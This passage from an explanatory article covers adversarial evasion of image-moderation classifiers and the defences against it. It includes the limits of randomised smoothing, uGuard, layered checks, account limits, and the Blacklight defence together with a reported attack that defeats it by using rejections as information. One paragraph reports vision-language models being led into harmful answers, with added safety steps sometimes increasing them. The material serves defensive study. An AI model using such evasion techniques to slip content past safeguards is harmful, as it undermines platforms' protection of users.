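can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the length is the square root of δ₁² + … + δₙ². The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, which for 99% is 2.33.

The guarantee covers very little. Suppose that σ is a quarter of the full pixel range and that 99% of the copies get the same label. Then R is 0.58. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture could alter each one by at most

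0.58 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.4/255.

Picture files can't store a change that small. To cover a change of 8/255 at every pixel, the noise would need a standard deviation of more than five times the full pixel range, and no classifier could recognise anything through it.

Voting also takes a lot of computation. Even if every copy gets the same label, it takes 688 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of all possible copies would get that label. A platform that receives a billion pictures a day would have to classify nearly 700 billion copies a day. It could use voting only on a few doubtful pictures, but that would miss evading pictures, which look acceptable to the software.

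### Covering only the unsafe part

A platform can also obscure the part of a picture that breaks the rules. In *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023) built a system called uGuard that does this for sexual pictures, cyberbullying and self-harm. They first tested five existing detectors on 50 explicit pictures. Perturbations prepared on a small public model cut the share that Clarifai's detector caught from 80% to 22%, and Google's from 90% to 76%.

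uGuard first splits a picture into its broad shapes and its fine detail. It assumes that most of the perturbation lies in the detail, so it rebuilds the detail from patterns learned from unaltered pictures. An adversarially trained classifier then checks the result. If it finds the picture unsafe, the software divides the picture into about 30 segments and picks out the ones that contributed most to the decision. With eight such segments, it tries all 256 combinations of blacking them out. It keeps the version that best satisfies two aims, making the classifier call the picture safe and covering as little as possible. If the picture still looks unsafe, it widens the black areas.

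The cleaning and the robust classifier did very well in the researchers' tests. Under AutoAttack, an ordinary classifier's accuracy on sexual pictures fell from 93% to 0%, while uGuard's fell only from 90% to 84%. On unaltered pictures, uGuard was about three to four percentage points less accurate than the ordinary classifier for sexual and self-harm pictures, but almost five points more accurate for cyberbullying.

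These figures look much better than the leaderboard's, partly because telling safe from unsafe is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories. A more worrying explanation is that nobody designed an attack against the cleaning step. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still be vulnerable and leave attacks on the reconstruction to future work. They claim only that uGuard is suitable for defending against known attacks.

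Blacking out the chosen segments changed the classifier's decision on 95% to 99.5% of the pictures, depending on the category. The blacked-out area covered 27% of the average sexual picture and 13–14% of the others. An older method for finding important regions changed every decision but covered more than 60% of the picture.

The paper reports that uGuard made 91.47% of "adversarial unsafe images found in the wild" safe. The test used 1,020 pictures from 4chan, Twitter and an archive of violent images, and the researchers judged by eye whether each result was safe. But they included only sexual and self-harm pictures that the system had already detected, and they don't report that anyone had altered them to evade detection. The figure therefore measures how well uGuard covers unsafe areas rather than how well it resists attacks.

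Covering part of a picture may be most useful after detection. Reviewers and police officers could look for a face or a location without seeing the worst of it. A user whose picture is wrongly flagged might get a black patch on it instead of losing the post. Covering can't help with a hateful meme, where the words and the picture may each be safe alone.

### When a second check helps

Decoding each upload once, as described earlier, stops files that show the classifier and the viewers different pictures. It does not stop perturbations that are part of the decoded picture, so a platform needs other checks too.

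Suppose that two checks each miss 30% of altered forbidden pictures. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they always miss the same pictures, the second check adds nothing and 30% get through. In general, the share that passes both is

m × t,

where *m* is the share that the first check misses and *t* is the share of those pictures that also fool the second. An attacker whose perturbations transfer well raises *t*. If two thirds of the pictures that fool the first check also fool the second, 20% get through instead of 9%.

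The advertisements from Tieba and Weibo show that real detectors can often miss the same pictures, even without computed perturbations. Each of the four detectors missed between 60% and 72% of the advertisements. If their mistakes had been independent, about 19% of the pictures would have got past all four, but 35.6% did. The true overlap was probably greater, because the researchers had discarded every picture that all four caught.

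A second classifier with a different architecture and training data should help more than another version of the first. Checks that don't depend on the same pixels are even better. A perturbation that hides nudity from a classifier doesn't hide a phone number from text recognition, and it can't change the account's age or the number of complaints about it.

More checks also cause more false alarms. If each of two checks wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pictures and the platform acts on either, up to 0.2% of harmless pictures are flagged. The platform can avoid this by acting only when both checks flag a picture, but would then miss 51% of the altered pictures in the example with independent errors. A sensible compromise is to remove a picture automatically if both checks flag it, and to send it to a reviewer if only one does.

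Extra safety steps can make a model give more harmful answers. In *Agentic Moderation*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) added a screening step and a reviewing step to four public vision-language models, then tried to make them answer harmful requests. The share of harmful answers fell from 68% to 53% on one model and from 71% to 63% on another. It stayed at 63% on a third and rose from 6% to 23% on Meta's LLaMA 3.2 Vision. Before the change, LLaMA had neither followed the request nor clearly refused it 73% of the time. The added steps roughly halved that share, so they apparently made the model better at answering harmful requests as well as refusing them.

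### Making each attempt expensive

The advertisers on Tieba overcame the filters by posting many versions of a picture. Suppose that each version has a 5% chance of passing and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the platform suspends the account after three flagged pictures, the attacker gets only three failures, and the chance falls to

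1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

The classifier is as easy to fool as before, but the attacker now needs about seven accounts for every picture that gets through. If a better classifier halves each version's chance of getting through to 2.5%, the attacker needs about 14. A platform therefore gets more benefit from the same classifier if it makes new accounts hard to obtain, for example by requiring a phone number.

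The rule fails if the attacker can test elsewhere. Somebody who rents the same moderation service a website uses can try all 20 versions there and upload only the one that passes. A good surrogate model helps in the same way. Suspension also does little against a campaign with many accounts, such as the largest campaign on Tieba.

This rule also suspends honest users. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pictures. A photographer who uploads 10,000 of them over several years can expect ten false flags and has a more than 99% chance of getting at least three. The platform should therefore let old flags expire. If it counts only flags from the last month, a user who uploads 30 pictures in that month has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of getting three false flags. Among a billion such users, about 4,000 would still be suspended every month. The actual number would be higher, because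 a person's pictures resemble one another and tend to cause the same mistake. Counting only flags that a reviewer has confirmed would prevent most of these suspensions but require more staff.

Limits on the number of uploads per account work best against attackers who learn from the system's responses. The score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries, which would take one account almost four months at 100 uploads a day. The limits don't affect transfer attacks, which may need only one upload.

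A platform can also look for the nearly identical pictures that a query attack produces. *Blacklight* (2022), by Huiying Li and colleagues, looks for them across accounts, so spreading the queries over several accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rounds the pixel values, computes hashes of many overlapping stretches of the picture and keeps a small selection of them. If a new upload shares enough hashes with an earlier one, the system rejects it.

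In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues got around such defences by using the rejections as information. Their attacker first finds out how different two pictures must be for the system to accept both, then keeps the remaining queries just different enough to be accepted. The defences had almost always stopped the original attacks, but the modified attacks succeeded almost every time on several collections of pictures.

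A platform could hide the rejection by accepting the upload and showing it to nobody, or by delaying its decision. But honest users can't appeal a removal they don't know about, and European law requires platforms to explain their decisions. Similar uploads are normal on a social network, where thousands of people post the same meme with small changes, so similarity is a better reason to check a picture again than to suspend a user.

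Human review helps most when reviewers' findings are used in automatic checks. The largest Tieba campaign posted 1,238 versions of one image. If reviewers looked at a random one in 10,000 of the pictures that passed, they would have only about a 12% chance of seeing any of those versions. But once a reviewer has seen one, the platform can search for similar pictures and for other posts with the same contact details. Reviewing posts as they become popular would find widely viewed evasions sooner but would miss pictures that circulate in small groups.

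### What researchers saw inside a deployed product

Most of these recommendations are old. In 2020, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues) reported what a team largely from Microsoft Research had learned from examining machine learning systems in its own organisation, which had millions of users. The paper doesn't name the product or give success rates, so outsiders can't check how serious the problems were. But the team had access to every software component and every model's parameters, which researchers who test a rented service never have.

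In the systems studied, weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model did not stop an invalid input, the models after it received material they weren't designed for and behaved unpredictably. Making each model more accurate would not have solved this. The software that decided which inputs were valid was also less robust than the models it protected.

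Even with full knowledge of a system, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that a system should stop answering after several wrong inputs. They also recommended using several models to check one another, but left open whether an attacker could fool all of them at once.

Replacing a weak model was slow because other software depended on its outputs following a particular pattern, and some systems had to keep the old version running until the new one had processed enough data. The team therefore preferred to leave the main model unchanged and put separate defences in front of it, which engineers could update quickly when a new attack appeared. This is an argument against relying on adversarial training, which changes the main model.

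### Why many systems had no defence

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks on machine learning. Nearly half had never heard of such attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

Several interviewees thought security was somebody else's job. One said the security staff were responsible for protecting the models, while others worked in companies where nobody was. The interviewees tested their models for accuracy and unusual inputs but almost never for deliberate attacks, and none monitored a running model for attacks. One engineer, whose company offered its models to customers over the internet, believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems, although the query attacks show that access to a model's answers can be enough.

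Money and time also mattered. An interviewee who worked on military intelligence, where attacks were a routine concern, said a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. Another said a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money. Many wanted ready-made defences in the software libraries they already used, but none knew of any.

Mink and colleagues recruited their interviewees on a freelancing website, and none listed content moderation as their work. The findings probably don't apply well to large platforms, which have security teams and face evasion every day. They may apply to a small website that rents a moderation service and has nobody to test it.

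In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology updated *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Against evasion attacks, it singles out adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which means proving that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. It warns that these methods reduce accuracy or require more computing power. The guide doesn't include a test that an upload filter could pass or fail. All three methods assume a limit on how far a picture may change, so they offer little protection against larger changes that willing viewers tolerate, such as inverted colours and covered patches.
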